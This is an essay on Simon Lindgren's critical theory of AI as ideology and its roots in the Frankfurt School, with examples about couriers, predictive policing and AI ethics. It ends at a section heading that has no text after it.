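# Simon Lindgren's account of AI as ideology

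## The Frankfurt School ideas behind Lindgren's account, 1930s to 1970s

Simon Lindgren is professor of sociology at Umeå University in Sweden and director of DIGSUM, a centre for research on the social dimensions of digital technology. In *Critical Theory of AI* (2023), Lindgren argues that artificial intelligence is a set of beliefs and power relations as well as a technology, and that talk about AI makes existing social arrangements look natural. On this account, AI is an ideology, meaning a body of beliefs and practices that helps to sustain a social order, often by hiding whose interests the order serves.

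Most of the ideas in Lindgren's argument are more than fifty years old and come from the Frankfurt School, the social theorists around the Institute for Social Research, which was founded in 1923. Lindgren draws on the philosophers Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse, and on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. They wanted to know why people go along with arrangements that harm them, and what part science and technology play in this.

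### Two kinds of theory

Horkheimer's *Traditional and Critical Theory*, published in 1937 and in English in 1972, gave the school its programme. Horkheimer used "traditional theory" to mean what most scientists mean by theory, which is a set of linked propositions, a few basic and the rest derived from them, that researchers revise when they conflict with the facts. Researchers use such a theory to make conditional predictions, for example that event q will occur under circumstances a, b, c and d, but event r will occur if d is absent.

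Horkheimer accepted this as a way of finding things out, and wanted people to develop it as fully as possible, since any future society will still have to cope with nature. He objected that researchers treat where a problem came from, who will use the answer and for what purpose as external to their science. Specialists take social reality as given while at work, then vote or join a party as citizens, and never connect the two activities.

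Critical theorists study society itself, including their own place in it. They aim to free people from domination as well as to describe their situation. They do not set out to remove one abuse or make some part of the system run better, and they distrust even words like "useful" and "productive", because these take their meaning from the present order. In a postscript, Horkheimer gave the goal as "man's emancipation from slavery". Criticism that helps people see and change the conditions that dominate them is called emancipatory critique.

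The programme rests on a claim about how people see the society they live in. Human work has shaped cities, fields and even woods, and history has shaped how people perceive them, yet each individual sees this world as a set of facts to accept. Nobody plans the economy as a whole, so its results, including wars, seem to be "an unchangeable force of nature, a fate beyond man's control". Horkheimer thought this was a mistake, because the division of labour and class distinctions come from human action, and people could in principle decide about them. Naturalization is the usual name for making something people created look like a fact of nature or a technical necessity, and it is probably the idea that Lindgren's account depends on most.

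Horkheimer acknowledged that there are "no general criteria for judging the critical theory as a whole". Failed predictions count against a scientific hypothesis, but critical theory has no equivalent test. Agreement from the oppressed would not show that the theory is right either, because ideology can limit the consciousness of any group, including workers. This makes it hard to tell a correct critique from one that is merely gloomy, though a researcher can still check who profits from an arrangement or whether an alternative has worked elsewhere.

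### Reason as an instrument

Ten years later, Horkheimer (1947) developed the separation of research from purpose into a theory of reason. In *Eclipse of Reason*, he distinguished subjective reason, which fits means to ends and takes the ends for granted, from objective reason, which asks whether the ends themselves are reasonable. Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists had worked with the objective kind. Horkheimer argued that modern thought has kept only the subjective kind, commonly called instrumental reason, which is essentially "the ability to calculate probabilities" and so to match means to a given end. In an earlier essay, *The End of Reason*, he had already described this as "the optimum adaptation of means to ends" and found it as indispensable in war as in business.

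If a lender has a model that predicts very accurately which applicants will repay, it can lend to the people most likely to return the money. This is entirely rational in the instrumental sense, but making the model more accurate doesn't help answer whether a society ought to distribute credit that way. The lender can add a fairness target to the model, but that target is then one more given end, which somebody had to choose on other grounds.

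Horkheimer went further and held that people had stopped believing in any other grounds. If reason can only serve ends, the statement that freedom is better than oppression sounds as empty as the statement that red is more beautiful than blue, and those who gain from a dictatorship have no rational objection to it. This is much more doubtful than the point about calculation. Horkheimer drew his evidence mainly from philosophers, above all positivists and pragmatists, and it shows little about how anyone else deliberates. People do give reasons when they argue about whether credit scoring is fair.

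### From mastery of nature to mastery of people

Horkheimer and Adorno made the historical side of the argument in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they wrote in American exile and first circulated in 1944. They used "enlightenment" to mean the advance of thought in general, from Greek myth onwards. The opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, begins with fear. People who could not control nature told myths to explain it and performed rites to sway it. Myth was therefore already an attempt to master nature, and science continues that attempt with far better means.

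Finding better means to an end requires treating things as countable and interchangeable, which ignores what makes each one particular. Horkheimer and Adorno compare an animal sacrificed on an altar with a rabbit in a laboratory. The sacrificed animal stood in for a particular person, and being chosen made it unique and holy, whereas the rabbit is a specimen that any other rabbit could replace. Markets treat human work in the same way, by turning unlike things into comparable quantities, so people are now handled by a method once used on nature.

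Controlling nature is also linked to controlling people in practice, because on any scale it takes organized labour, in which some people give orders and others carry them out. The chapter illustrates this with Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, whose song no listener can escape. He stops the rowers' ears with wax and orders them to row with all their might, then has himself tied to the mast, where he can listen but cannot act on what he hears. The rowers work without pleasure while their master enjoys the song without taking part, and all of them survive by suppressing their own impulses. In "The Revolt of Nature", a later chapter of *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer wrote that the story of how people subdued nature is also the story of how people subdued one another.

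The last step is naturalization, in which an order that people made comes to look like fate. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that people adapt to the economic and technical apparatus because their survival depends on it. Social injustice then appears "in the guise of brutal facts", as safe from challenge as a medicine man under the protection of the gods. This is what they mean when they write that enlightenment falls back into myth. They add that the rulers themselves do not believe in the necessity they sometimes invoke.

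This argument is weak as history. Homer's story is used as an allegory, which is not evidence, and the resemblance between counting things and counting people does not show that one led to the other. The practical link is stronger because large projects do need coordination, but it does not settle whether coordination has to mean domination. *Domination by nature* (2025), an article on the book's central claim, notes that readers have interpreted that claim in many different ways.

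Horkheimer and Adorno do not seem to have given up on reason, although they are commonly read that way. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) argues against that reading and cites their stated wish to prepare a "positive conception of enlightenment". In the opening chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, they blame "a social context which induces blindness" and explicitly do not blame technology as such. They also argue that language and machines can only be used to control everyone if everyone can use them, which gives the ruled some control over these tools too.

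### Marcuse on technology

Marcuse wrote more fully about machines than anyone else in the school. In *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, Marcuse (1941) distinguished technics, the apparatus of industry, transport and communication, from technology, the whole social process that includes the people who direct and use that apparatus. He argued that technics can promote either authoritarianism or liberty, and either scarcity or abundance. Nazi Germany was his example of a highly efficient economy used for terror.

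The essay's main idea is technological rationality, a way of thinking in which everything is judged by efficiency and control. Early modern individualists had expected people to test society's demands by their own reasoning. Marcuse argued that in an economy of giant firms, people are considered reasonable when they perform well by standards somebody else has set, and their freedom is reduced to picking the best means to a goal they did not choose.

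Marcuse illustrated this with a motorist on a long trip. The driver picks a route from the highway map, signs mark where to stop and what to admire, and the parking places are where the view is best. Marcuse writes, "Others have done the thinking for him, and perhaps for the better." The trip is safer and more comfortable as a result, and anyone who insisted on ignoring the directions would be a crank. The example is good because it involves no deception. People follow the directions because doing so is sensible, and protest comes to look irrational as well as hopeless.

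The workplace version is less benign. The engineer F. W. Taylor's scientific management was supposed to replace the arbitrary power of bosses with exact knowledge. Laws binding on both sides were supposed to settle a worker's complaint, but managers still handled it.

By the 1960s Marcuse had a darker view of the apparatus. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) argued that dependence on a master or a lord was gradually giving way to dependence on an "objective order of things", such as economic laws and the market. Marcuse granted that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well, but did not think this made technology neutral. In Marcuse's view, modern science treats nature as material for any purpose, and a method open to every purpose will in practice serve the purposes of whoever is in charge. Technical production also shapes a whole culture once it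 becomes universal. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, an essay on left-wing critiques of AI, quotes Marcuse's strongest version of the point, that interests of domination "enter the very construction of the technical apparatus".

*One-Dimensional Man* also contains the idea of false needs. It describes a society that is affluent but "irrational as a whole", because its productivity gets in the way of free human development. Marcuse calls needs false when particular social interests impose them on people and satisfying them keeps toil and injustice going. He includes much of the wish to relax and consume as advertisements suggest. He thought individuals must judge for themselves which needs are false, but could do so only once they were free enough. This means people can't apply the test while they are unfree, when it would be most useful.

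Marcuse still believed that technology could serve liberation. Domínguez Sánchez-Pinilla (2025), in *La teoría crítica de la tecnología y la emancipación posible*, traces this belief to the closing pages of the 1941 essay. There Marcuse wrote that technics holds individuals back only while it is part of a social apparatus that perpetuates scarcity. He argued that mechanization could cut the time and energy people spend on survival, leaving more for a life of their own choosing, and that campaigns against technology as such would only help those who treat human needs as a by-product.

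This fits awkwardly with the later claim that domination is built into the machines. If that claim is right, new owners are not enough, and a free society would need different machines and perhaps a different science. Marcuse accepted this conclusion, but Jürgen Habermas, of the school's next generation, rejected it in 1968. Domínguez Sánchez-Pinilla defends it, while conceding that the idea of a political transformation of science has a shrinking audience.

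### Fromm on conformity

Fromm helped shape the school's early theory, as *Revisiting Max Horkheimer's Early Critical Theory* recounts, but left the Institute in the late 1930s, around the time when Horkheimer began to work closely with Adorno. Fromm wanted to explain the psychology of why people want to fit in. In *Escape from Freedom* (1941), he argued that modern people have lost the ties that once defined who they were, and that many escape the resulting loneliness by becoming what their culture expects, until borrowed opinions feel like their own. In *The Sane Society* (1955), he described alienated people as no longer experiencing themselves as the creators of their acts, and as obeying the results of those acts as if the results were their masters.

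*The Revolution of Hope: Toward a Humanized Technology* (1968) applies this to the computer age. Fromm thought two principles guided technological society: that people ought to do whatever is technically possible, and that they should aim for maximum efficiency and output. The first is a very pure form of naturalization, because if being possible is reason enough to build something, nobody has to decide whether to build it. Fromm came closest of the four to a programme of reform. He wanted planners to make human well-being their goal, and ordinary people to take an active part in decisions at work and in politics.

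### Three ways to be ideological

All four use the word or idea of ideology for several different faults in beliefs. The philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished these faults in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). A belief can be ideological because it is false, because it supports domination, or because it has a suspect origin, meaning that people hold it from motives they could not admit to.

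Each charge needs its own evidence. Take the belief that people with low credit scores do not deserve loans. To show that it is false, one has to examine what the scores measure and argue about what makes someone deserving. To show that it supports domination, one has to show that borrowers or voters would challenge the lending system more if they stopped believing it. The belief could have this effect even if it were true, and proving it false would not prove that it has the effect. To show that its origin is suspect, one needs historical evidence about who spread it and why others took it up, and even a suspect origin would not prove the belief false.

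The Frankfurt writers did not always separate the charge that people are mistaken from the charge that what they think or do supports domination. When Horkheimer says that people take society for a force of nature, he is accusing them of an error. Marcuse's motorist makes no error, so a critic of the highway has to show that the driver's compliance supports domination, which is harder than it sounds. An account of AI as ideology has to show both, and a critic who catches a technology company in a false claim has shown only the error.

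### Is the theory of technology out of date?

Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, argue that historical change has made the first generation's theory partly outdated. Marcuse was writing about assembly lines and highways, and the first generation pictured technology as machinery that invades social life from outside. People now conduct friendships and love affairs through digital devices, so the line between technical and social activity no longer holds. These technologies are also not total systems of control. Even the older machines were ambiguous. A washing machine is a commodity and a product of industrial capitalism, but it also freed people, mostly women, from hours of drudgery. The early theorists had little to say about how the public might resist or redirect technology.

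Delanty and Harris do not think this discredits the school. They point out that later work on surveillance capitalism, in which firms turn records of people's behaviour into a product, seems to confirm the old fears. Their main answer, however, is to keep the school's method and drop much of its theory of technology. The method is immanent critique, which means identifying where a society's practice contradicts the norms it professes and looking there for possibilities of change. One contradiction they propose to study is between the scientific ideal of shared research and the market's demand for predictable returns.

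This seems a reasonable trade, but it gives the critic more to prove. The older theory held that modern technology mostly dominates people. Immanent critique doesn't assume this, so anyone who applies it to a new technology has to show from the case itself who dominates whom, and how.

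## 2020 to 2023: Lindgren describes AI as myth and ideology

Lindgren published the first version of his argument in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), written with Jonny Holmström, a colleague at Umeå. They complained that the people who build AI also do most of the research on it. These researchers mainly ask whether a system does what its makers intended, or whether it is efficient and responsible enough. Lindgren and Holmström wanted social scientists to study the political and economic conditions in which people build and use AI. This version of the argument does not draw on the Frankfurt School.

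They proposed four building blocks for this work. Researchers should study humans and machines together, in their social context, and treat AI agents as social actors on equal terms with people. They should study how people talk about AI, because this talk helps make AI what it is. They should also examine how datafication, the conversion of social life into data, affects their own methods, since very large datasets can crowd out slower work such as ethnography.

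The later account of ideology grew out of the building block about talk. It uses the idea of an interpretive frame, the shared assumptions, expectations, images and stories through which a group makes sense of a machine. People act on these frames, so the same machine can have quite different effects depending on how they think of it. Hospital managers who think of a diagnostic program as a second opinion will train doctors to question its results, while managers who think of it as a replacement for doctors will hire fewer of them.

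This idea comes from science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how social groups shape scientific knowledge and machines. Lindgren and Holmström cite Wiebe Bijker, Trevor Pinch and Bruno Latour, but no Frankfurt School authors. They mention ideologies only in passing.

Lindgren and Holmström's article already includes the claim about inevitability, however. They take it from Lagerkvist, a contributor to the special issue that their article introduces. Lagerkvist argued that AI's promoters present it as the only set of solutions to society's problems, and that this closes off other possible futures. Yet Lindgren and Holmström write that AI agents will "unavoidably become increasingly interwoven" in society, including in policing and warfare, where governments decide what to buy.

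The forecast was good, and a person can expect AI to spread and still believe, without contradiction, that people could decide otherwise. A forecast becomes ideological when somebody uses it as a reason to stop deciding. Without that distinction, anyone who criticizes claims of inevitability would have to object to every accurate prediction.

### Empty signifier and mythology

Lindgren next edited the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which has 76 chapters by 127 authors. In a *Book review* (2024) of it, Jürgen Rudolph finds that the Frankfurt School influenced Lindgren and the contributors, and quotes two descriptions of AI from Lindgren's introduction.

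Lindgren describes AI as an "empty signifier". A signifier is a word or sign, as distinct from what it stands for. The political theorist Ernesto Laclau called a signifier empty when it has so little fixed content that groups with different demands can all unite in support of it. "Trustworthy AI" in European policy is a plausible example, because companies, regulators and campaigners can all endorse it while wanting different things. Lindgren probably took the term from Laclau, since *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research* (Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren, 2024) quotes an earlier book in which Lindgren used the discourse theory of Laclau and Chantal Mouffe to analyse texts.

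Using the term "AI" loosely has practical effects. A program that plays chess well and a program that ranks job applicants may have little in common, but if both are called "AI", the success of one makes the other seem more credible.

Lindgren also describes AI as a mythology, which people constantly repeat and perform in marketing, at conferences, in business manifestos and in "overblown media reporting". A myth in this sense is a story that gains authority through retelling, and it may contain much truth. Rudolph also quotes the later book, where Lindgren writes that myths about AI "animate it as magic". This matters to his argument because people who think of a machine as magical are less likely to ask who built it, who paid for it and who did the work.

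The two descriptions are in some tension. If "AI" meant nothing, Lindgren could not call the reporting overblown, because there would be no claims to exaggerate. The sensible reading is that the word is vague but claims about particular systems can be tested.

Later research supports the part about marketing better than the part about the press. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, found that influential technology commentators draw false equivalences between human and artificial intelligence in their public statements. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed three leading US daily newspapers and found a mostly cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. "Overblown" therefore describes these newspapers poorly, though three elite papers are a small part of the media. Their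 articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

### From independent force to existing power

Lindgren presented *Critical Theory of AI* at Umeå University in May 2023, and Polity published it that October. Its first four chapters are "AI and critical theory", "AI assemblage", "Ideology behind AI" and "Ideology within AI". The last two of these titles distinguish the beliefs that drive AI's development from the values that people build into the systems.

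According to *Algorithmic capitalism* (2023), Ove Christensen's review of the book, Lindgren starts by objecting to the usual definitions of AI, which describe either the technology or its uses. He argues that both treat technology as a separate thing that arrives in the world and that people can then use or leave alone. He instead treats AI as an assemblage, a working whole made of unlike parts: machines, data, people, firms, laws and ideas. Latour illustrated this idea with a gunman, who is more than a gun plus a man.

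On this view, the claim that "AI will transform work" leaves out the people who decide how work changes. Software may make it cheap to split a job into small tasks, but managers decide whether to split it, and legislators decide what employers owe the workers who do them.

The argument in Christensen's summary and quotations is roughly that when people present technology as an independent force, its effects seem inevitable, political choices look like adaptation, and those who already have power gain. One narrative that Lindgren discusses is disruption, in which new technology sweeps away old ways of doing things and moves history forward. Christensen mentions food couriers among the workers whom platform companies affect, and their case can illustrate the whole argument.

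The story of disruption presents technology as the actor. Saying that an app "disrupts" the restaurant trade leaves out the investors, managers and courts. Lindgren replies that technology is "not an autonomous force" and belongs to political economy, meaning who owns what and who works for whom. His argument draws at least as much on science and technology studies (STS) as on the Frankfurt School, because he explicitly calls for the perspective of "the social shaping of technology". The closest Frankfurt sources are Horkheimer, who thought people mistake an unplanned economy for a force of nature, and Marcuse. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* quotes a passage in which Marcuse called technology "always a historical-social project".

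According to Christensen's review, Lindgren regards even talk of technology's "consequences" as ideological. That claim needs qualification, since such talk misleads only when it hides a decision, and the review itself goes on to list consequences of AI, including carbon emissions.

If the app is seen as acting by itself, couriers' loss of sick pay and job security seems like a natural event, such as a drought. Horkheimer and Adorno described injustice taking on the appearance of brute fact in this way. Fromm made a similar complaint, that technological society treats whatever is possible as something people ought to do. The argument is strong here because claims of inevitability are easy to test. Spain passed a law in 2021 that presumes platform couriers to be employees, and the software did not prevent it. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå, made the general point again on a Carnegie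 Council podcast in July 2026, arguing that AI reflects deliberate human decisions.

Whether couriers should count as employees is a political question. Once people accept app-based work as inevitable, they are more likely to ask how couriers can retrain or how the law can keep up. Umeå University's talk announcement, *Beyond AI Solutionism*, describes a common belief that AI can solve anything "if only we take care of the potential side effects". People then debate the side effects but not whether to adopt the system. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) similarly argues that common narratives shape the space in which people negotiate over technology.

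Marcuse is the main source here. A courier who learns how to rank well in the app acts as sensibly as Marcuse's motorist. The critic can therefore object only to a legislature or a public that could change the rules but treats them as fixed.

The last claim is that the powerful gain. Lindgren writes that the technology industry "has always tended to serve existing power relations", despite its celebration of disruption. This is doubtful as a claim about particular companies, since newcomers have taken much business from taxi owners, newspapers and record labels. It is more convincing about employers and workers. A delivery platform gets labour without taking on an employer's usual obligations, a kind of advantage that is older than the industry. Marcuse again comes closest to this claim when he writes, in a line that the Handbook contributor Timcke quotes, that domination extends itself "not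 only through technology but as technology".

A platform's gain does not show that talk of disruption produced it, because a platform with enough money and good lawyers might have obtained the same rules without such talk. This causal claim needs case studies more than any other part of the argument. Good evidence would be a legislature that dropped a bill because its members thought resistance was pointless, or couriers who gave up organizing for the same reason.

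This match between the argument and Frankfurt authors is inferred from the older texts, and it is uneven. Lindgren and Holmström had already rejected the idea of technology as an independent force, and had borrowed the point about inevitability, without drawing on Horkheimer or Marcuse. They also knew that technologies embody power. The Frankfurt School seems mainly to add an explanation of why people comply and a firmer link between their compliance and the advantage others gain from it.

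In 2020 Lindgren and Holmström wanted researchers to regard the agency of humans and machines as equal. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about disruption, according to which people credit machines with too much agency. Kajava and Sawhney, in the Handbook, recommend not using words like "agency" and "autonomy" for AI at all. Latour's idea of delegation offers a solution. Engineers delegate a task to a machine, and the machine then affects what other people do, but a researcher can still trace the task back to the engineers. This works only if the researcher does trace it back, and a theory of equal agency gives no particular reason to do so.

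### Two concepts of ideology

Christensen thinks highly of the book but objects that it uses two concepts of ideology without weighing one against the other. One is false consciousness, the Marxist view that the ideas of the ruling class mislead people about their own situation. The other comes from Michel Foucault, who held that knowledge and power develop together. In his account, institutions establish certain statements as true, which affects how people can live and how they understand themselves.

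Critiquing ideology conflicts with Foucault's theory of power. A critic who says that people are deceived has to know the truth they are missing, but in Foucault's theory no one can state that truth from a position outside power. Foucault was wary of the word "ideology" partly for this reason.

Lindgren's best reply would be to use the two concepts for different purposes, much as Geuss separates the charge that a belief is false from the charge that it supports domination. The belief that courier work must be insecure is false in the ordinary sense, and the Spanish law is enough to show this without a theory of a deceived population. Foucault's method is suited to explaining how talk of disruption comes to count as expertise, or how couriers come to think of themselves as entrepreneurs, which they may do without believing anything false.

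Some of Lindgren's other work already takes this approach. Ericson and colleagues use Laclau and Mouffe's theory to study how words take on meaning from their positions around a few central terms, which doesn't require assuming that the writers are deceived. Lindgren also seems comfortable mixing traditions. The notice for Umeå University's *TAIGA Seminar on Critical Theory and AI with Simon Lindgren* (2025) presents critical theory, broadly understood, as common ground for researchers from different fields, without trying to make their approaches uniform. That is a reasonable way to organize a research group, but it doesn't reconcile two conflicting premises in one argument.

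With this reply, Lindgren could still say that the belief in inevitability is false and serves the powerful. But he would need separate evidence for the larger claim that talk about AI deceives people about their own interests.

### Critique when AI produces the culture

*Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (Berry, 2025) does not discuss Lindgren, but it raises a more radical objection that applies to ideology critique in general. Berry shares Lindgren's starting point, and uses "computational ideology" for the tendency to see computation as an independent force rather than as infrastructure that people made. But Berry doubts that exposing this ideology will be enough. Traditional critics looked for real conditions behind misleading appearances. Appearance and reality become harder to separate when AI systems generate the texts and images that critics interpret, and increasingly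 help to interpret them. The same systems may also have shaped the critics' own judgement.

Berry calls this situation the Inversion, after a worry among YouTube's engineers. In 2013 about half of the site's traffic came from bots posing as people, and some employees feared that the fraud detection system would start treating bots as real and humans as fake. Berry's other main example is music streaming, where operators generate endless ambient tracks by computer, have networks of fake users play them, and collect the payments. By one estimate, up to 10% of all streams in 2021 were artificial.

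The streaming case is also the best reply to Berry, who can say exactly what lies beneath the surface: the tracks have almost no human audience, and someone is collecting money from the platform. People can discover this by following accounts and payments, without having to tell human music from synthetic music by ear. Most of what Lindgren needs to know about disruption is of this kind, such as who owns the platform, the terms of the contracts and who lobbied for which rule.

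Berry's proposed method is also close to Lindgren's. "Constellational analysis", which Berry adapts from the critic Walter Benjamin, means studying together, for example, an image generator's training data, mathematical models, interface, artistic output and effects on labour. A scholar who treats AI as an assemblage would study much the same things.

Berry is probably right that checking will take more effort, especially if people rely on AI summaries of the contracts and accounts themselves. Berry's claim that people are entering a "post-consciousness", in which individual and synthetic consciousness blur, is much less well supported. Berry's examples are compulsive TikTok use and the spread of fake news, which both have more ordinary explanations.

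### Gaps in the Handbook

Rudolph recommends the Handbook without reservation but points out that it has little on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. ChatGPT appears only once in the index. Rudolph explains that academic books lag behind events, which is fair for a volume published in 2023. A better defence is that the argument about myth concerns how people talk about AI, and other scholars have since applied similar ideas to chatbots. McKelvey and colleagues (2024) introduced a special issue inspired by ChatGPT's launch, and cite Lindgren among the works of critical AI studies. *Ask Me Anything* (2026) traces the hype around ChatGPT through company websites and prominent technology figures' posts, and attributes it to media spectacle and opportunism.

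However, the public can check myths about chatbots more easily, because anyone can try a chatbot and compare it with the advertising. Few people could do this with the airport facial recognition and traffic cameras that appear in the Handbook.

Rudolph also counts 123 of the 127 authors as based in Western countries. Two of the others work in South Africa, one in Japan and one in India. No chapter comes from China, and the index lists only one page that discusses it. Rudolph acknowledges that contributions from elsewhere must have been hard to find, and notes that Okolo's chapter documents how far Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia trail in AI publications.

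A case in the Handbook considerably strengthens Lindgren's argument. Birhane and Talat describe Te Hiku, a project in which Māori speakers in New Zealand built speech recognition for their endangered language. About 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days, and the resulting model was 86% accurate. The community decided what it wanted the system for and then built it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can only adapt to AI.

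The absence of China is harder to excuse. The disruption story is about private companies that present their own plans as progress, and Lindgren's conclusion about who gains depends on private companies being in charge. Where a government directs much of AI's development, officials may present it as inevitable for other reasons, and different people may gain.

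## The 2023 book on power within AI systems and on emancipation

In the later chapters of *Critical Theory of AI*, Lindgren turns from what people believe about AI to the systems themselves. He asks how they carry power over workers and the people they classify, and who should set their rules.

### The people inside the assemblage

Calling AI an assemblage can obscure the people in it. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) points out in *How do we visualise an assemblage?* that Lindgren raises this problem himself. He quotes Tarleton Gillespie's worry that such language obscures those who debate the models, clean the training data and tune the parameters. He also quotes Nick Seaver, who pictures these systems as huge networked boxes "with hundreds of hands reaching into them". Seaver's picture is useful because it directs researchers to find out whose hands they are and what each person can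 change.

Lindgren takes much of the remaining theory from French writers. Foucault's "apparatus" is an arrangement of laws, institutions, buildings, moral rules and scientific knowledge through which power works, often without anyone directing the whole. According to Christensen's review, *Algorithmic capitalism*, Lindgren places humans and AI together inside a broader "machinery" of this kind, society itself. Foucault thought power creates things as well as forbidding them. For example, a credit score can block a loan, but it also creates a type of person, the risky borrower, that banks then write policies about.

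The idea of interpellation comes from the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser. His example was a policeman who calls out "Hey, you there!" in the street. A passer-by who turns round has accepted that the call was meant for them. On this view, ideology works by addressing people in a role, which they accept by responding, and it can do this without false claims.

Lindgren accepts Latour's view that machines affect what people do, but he denies that machines determine what society is like. He can therefore say both that a program makes a real difference and that people could have arranged things differently.

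Almost anything can belong to an assemblage, so calling AI one explains little until the researcher says which connection matters in the case being studied.

### Ideology within AI

Christensen reports that Lindgren finds that people build thoroughly traditional values into AI systems. Ericson, Lindgren and a third co-author later described the mechanism, arguing that a system that infers the future from past data strengthens existing power relations and embeds them "in naturalised form" in technical infrastructure, where they may be harder to fight than before.

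The following hypothetical example does not come from Lindgren. Districts A and B each have 100 offences a month. A police commander sends 60 patrols to A and 40 to B, perhaps out of habit, and each patrol detects 1% of the offences in its district. The police therefore record 60 offences in A and 40 in B. A model trained on these records recommends sending 60% of patrols to A, and the next month's records match its forecast.

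The 60 to 40 split doesn't reflect any difference between the districts. A commander who had started with 70 and 30 would have got 70 and 30 back. The forecast presents the commander's choice as a measurement, so an officer who reads it has no obvious reason to see it as a choice. This can happen without anyone disliking the people of District A.

The model preserves the gap, but the gap grows if the police concentrate patrols more heavily than the records suggest. If they allot patrols in proportion to the square of recorded offences, the split becomes 69 to 31 after one round and 84 to 16 after the next.

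An analyst who has only the crime records can't find the error, because the police would also record 60 and 40 offences if they sent 50 patrols to each district and A really had 120 offences to B's 80. With a patrol log, the analyst can correct for it by dividing recorded offences by patrols. This gives 1 for each district in the original case, but 1.2 and 0.8 if crime really differs. The analyst could also use victim surveys, which depend less on where officers happen to be, or ask the commander to swap the two districts' patrol numbers for a month. If the records then change to 40 and 60, they reflect where the police patrol.

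In real cases, doubling the patrols rarely doubles detection, patrols may deter some offences, and people who distrust the police may not report crimes to them. But analysts can estimate how much these familiar statistical problems matter.

The example supports a narrower claim than Lindgren's, that past inequality reappears as a seemingly objective result when earlier decisions shaped the data and nobody corrects for them. It doesn't show that prediction from past data is conservative in general. An analyst with the same records and the patrol log could show that the police had over-patrolled District A for years. The example also doesn't show that power is always harder to fight in technical form. A model's inputs can be audited if the police disclose them, while a commander's hunch leaves nothing for a lawyer to examine.

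A critical theorist would probably care more about what the example leaves out. Legislators decide what counts as an offence, and patrols are much better at finding street drug dealing than unpaid wages. Moving to an even split would change neither fact.

There is also some evidence about the values of the people who develop the methods. Ericson and colleagues describe a study in which Abeba Birhane and co-authors examined 100 much-cited papers from leading machine learning conferences. Only 15% of the papers linked their work to a societal need, and 1% discussed possible negative effects. Their central values included performance and efficiency, roughly as Marcuse would have predicted. This is indirect evidence about systems in use, because a police force that buys a model also has its own purposes.

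Lindgren goes much further by drawing on Yarden Katz's *Artificial Whiteness*. In Christensen's summary, Katz argues that AI is a "technology of whiteness" that serves a logic of white supremacy. The patrol mechanism would reproduce racial inequality if the commander's habit had followed race, but it would reproduce any other habit equally, so it can't support a claim about AI as such. The Māori speech recognition project in Lindgren's own Handbook is a counterexample to Katz's claim.

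### Workers and subjects

Christensen mentions that the people who work on AI systems include underpaid workers in the Global South, who give feedback to image recognition programs. Buyers who think of the finished program as magical are unlikely to ask what these workers earn.

AI also changes how managers treat employees whose jobs remain. Ericson and colleagues distinguish attempts to replace workers from using AI to regiment them, as in Amazon's warehouses. Lindgren calls the wider system "algorithmically driven digital capitalism".

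This is the easiest part of the book's argument to check, because pay, hours and contracts leave records. Often the cause will turn out to lie outside the software. A firm could build the same image recognition program with well-paid workers and charge more for it. That fits Lindgren's aim of directing attention to political economy, but it also means that many of the remedies are ordinary labour law.

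The claim about subjects is harder to test. According to Christensen, Lindgren holds that the way technology addresses individuals helps make them the subjects they are. Suppose a delivery app calls its couriers "partners" and shows each one a ranking. A courier who checks the ranking every morning and feels ashamed when it falls has answered the call in Althusser's sense. Another might accept the same label to get paid, then go to a union meeting in the evening. A researcher would have to talk to the two couriers to tell them apart, because they would look identical in the app's data.

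### Is AI ethics too narrow?

In the announcement of his May 2023 talk on the book, Lindgren warned that social analysis of AI could narrow to questions of ethics, responsibility and fairness. He considered these issues important but objected to an "AI first" perspective on them, and wanted to discuss them in terms of "power and contention".

The two districts illustrate what he seems to mean. An ethics board that starts from the model will ask whether the forecast is biased, whether anyone can explain it and who is responsible for mistakes. If the board does its job well, the police will split their patrols evenly. But the board will not ask whether residents would rather have street lighting, or why the police, rather than the residents, choose the software.

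Lindgren and Dignum published the Handbook chapter *Beyond AI Solutionism* in 2023. In the Umeå University talk of the same title, the speaker wanted social scientists to bring their criticism of AI as a cure-all into projects with other disciplines. This stance is more cooperative than the attack on "AI first" thinking might suggest.

The philosopher Rosalie Waelen (2023) gives reason to doubt the contrast between ethics and critique. In *A critical approach to AI ethics*, Waelen argues that AI ethics resembles critical theory because it identifies what is morally at stake in a technology and how to improve it so that AI "empowers rather than controls us".

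Many common principles fit this description. Transparency gives a rejected borrower the power to find out why the bank refused. Accountability protects people subject to someone else's decision. If these principles are about power, an ethicist who takes them seriously will ask most of Lindgren's questions.

The choice of principles in AI ethics guidelines gives Lindgren some support, however. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines in 2019 and found transparency in 73 of them but solidarity in only six. Solidarity concerns how benefits and harms are shared. Such guidelines are usually not binding, so a company can endorse an emancipatory principle without changing what it does.

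Waelen and Lindgren are probably both right, because Waelen's argument describes what the field is for, while Lindgren's complaint is fairest against institutions that use ethics as a checklist. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, similarly argues that some critics in the wider dispute judge one kind of AI ethics by the goals of another. Some ethicists have moved towards Lindgren's position. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, calls for an alliance between AI ethics and critical theories, including feminist and postcolonial ones.

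Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, criticize two positions as reductive: the dogma that only better technology can fix society's imperfections, and a scepticism that dwells on the unacceptable risks of AI. Lindgren avoids the second criticism only if he can say what an acceptable system would look like.

### Who would set the norms?

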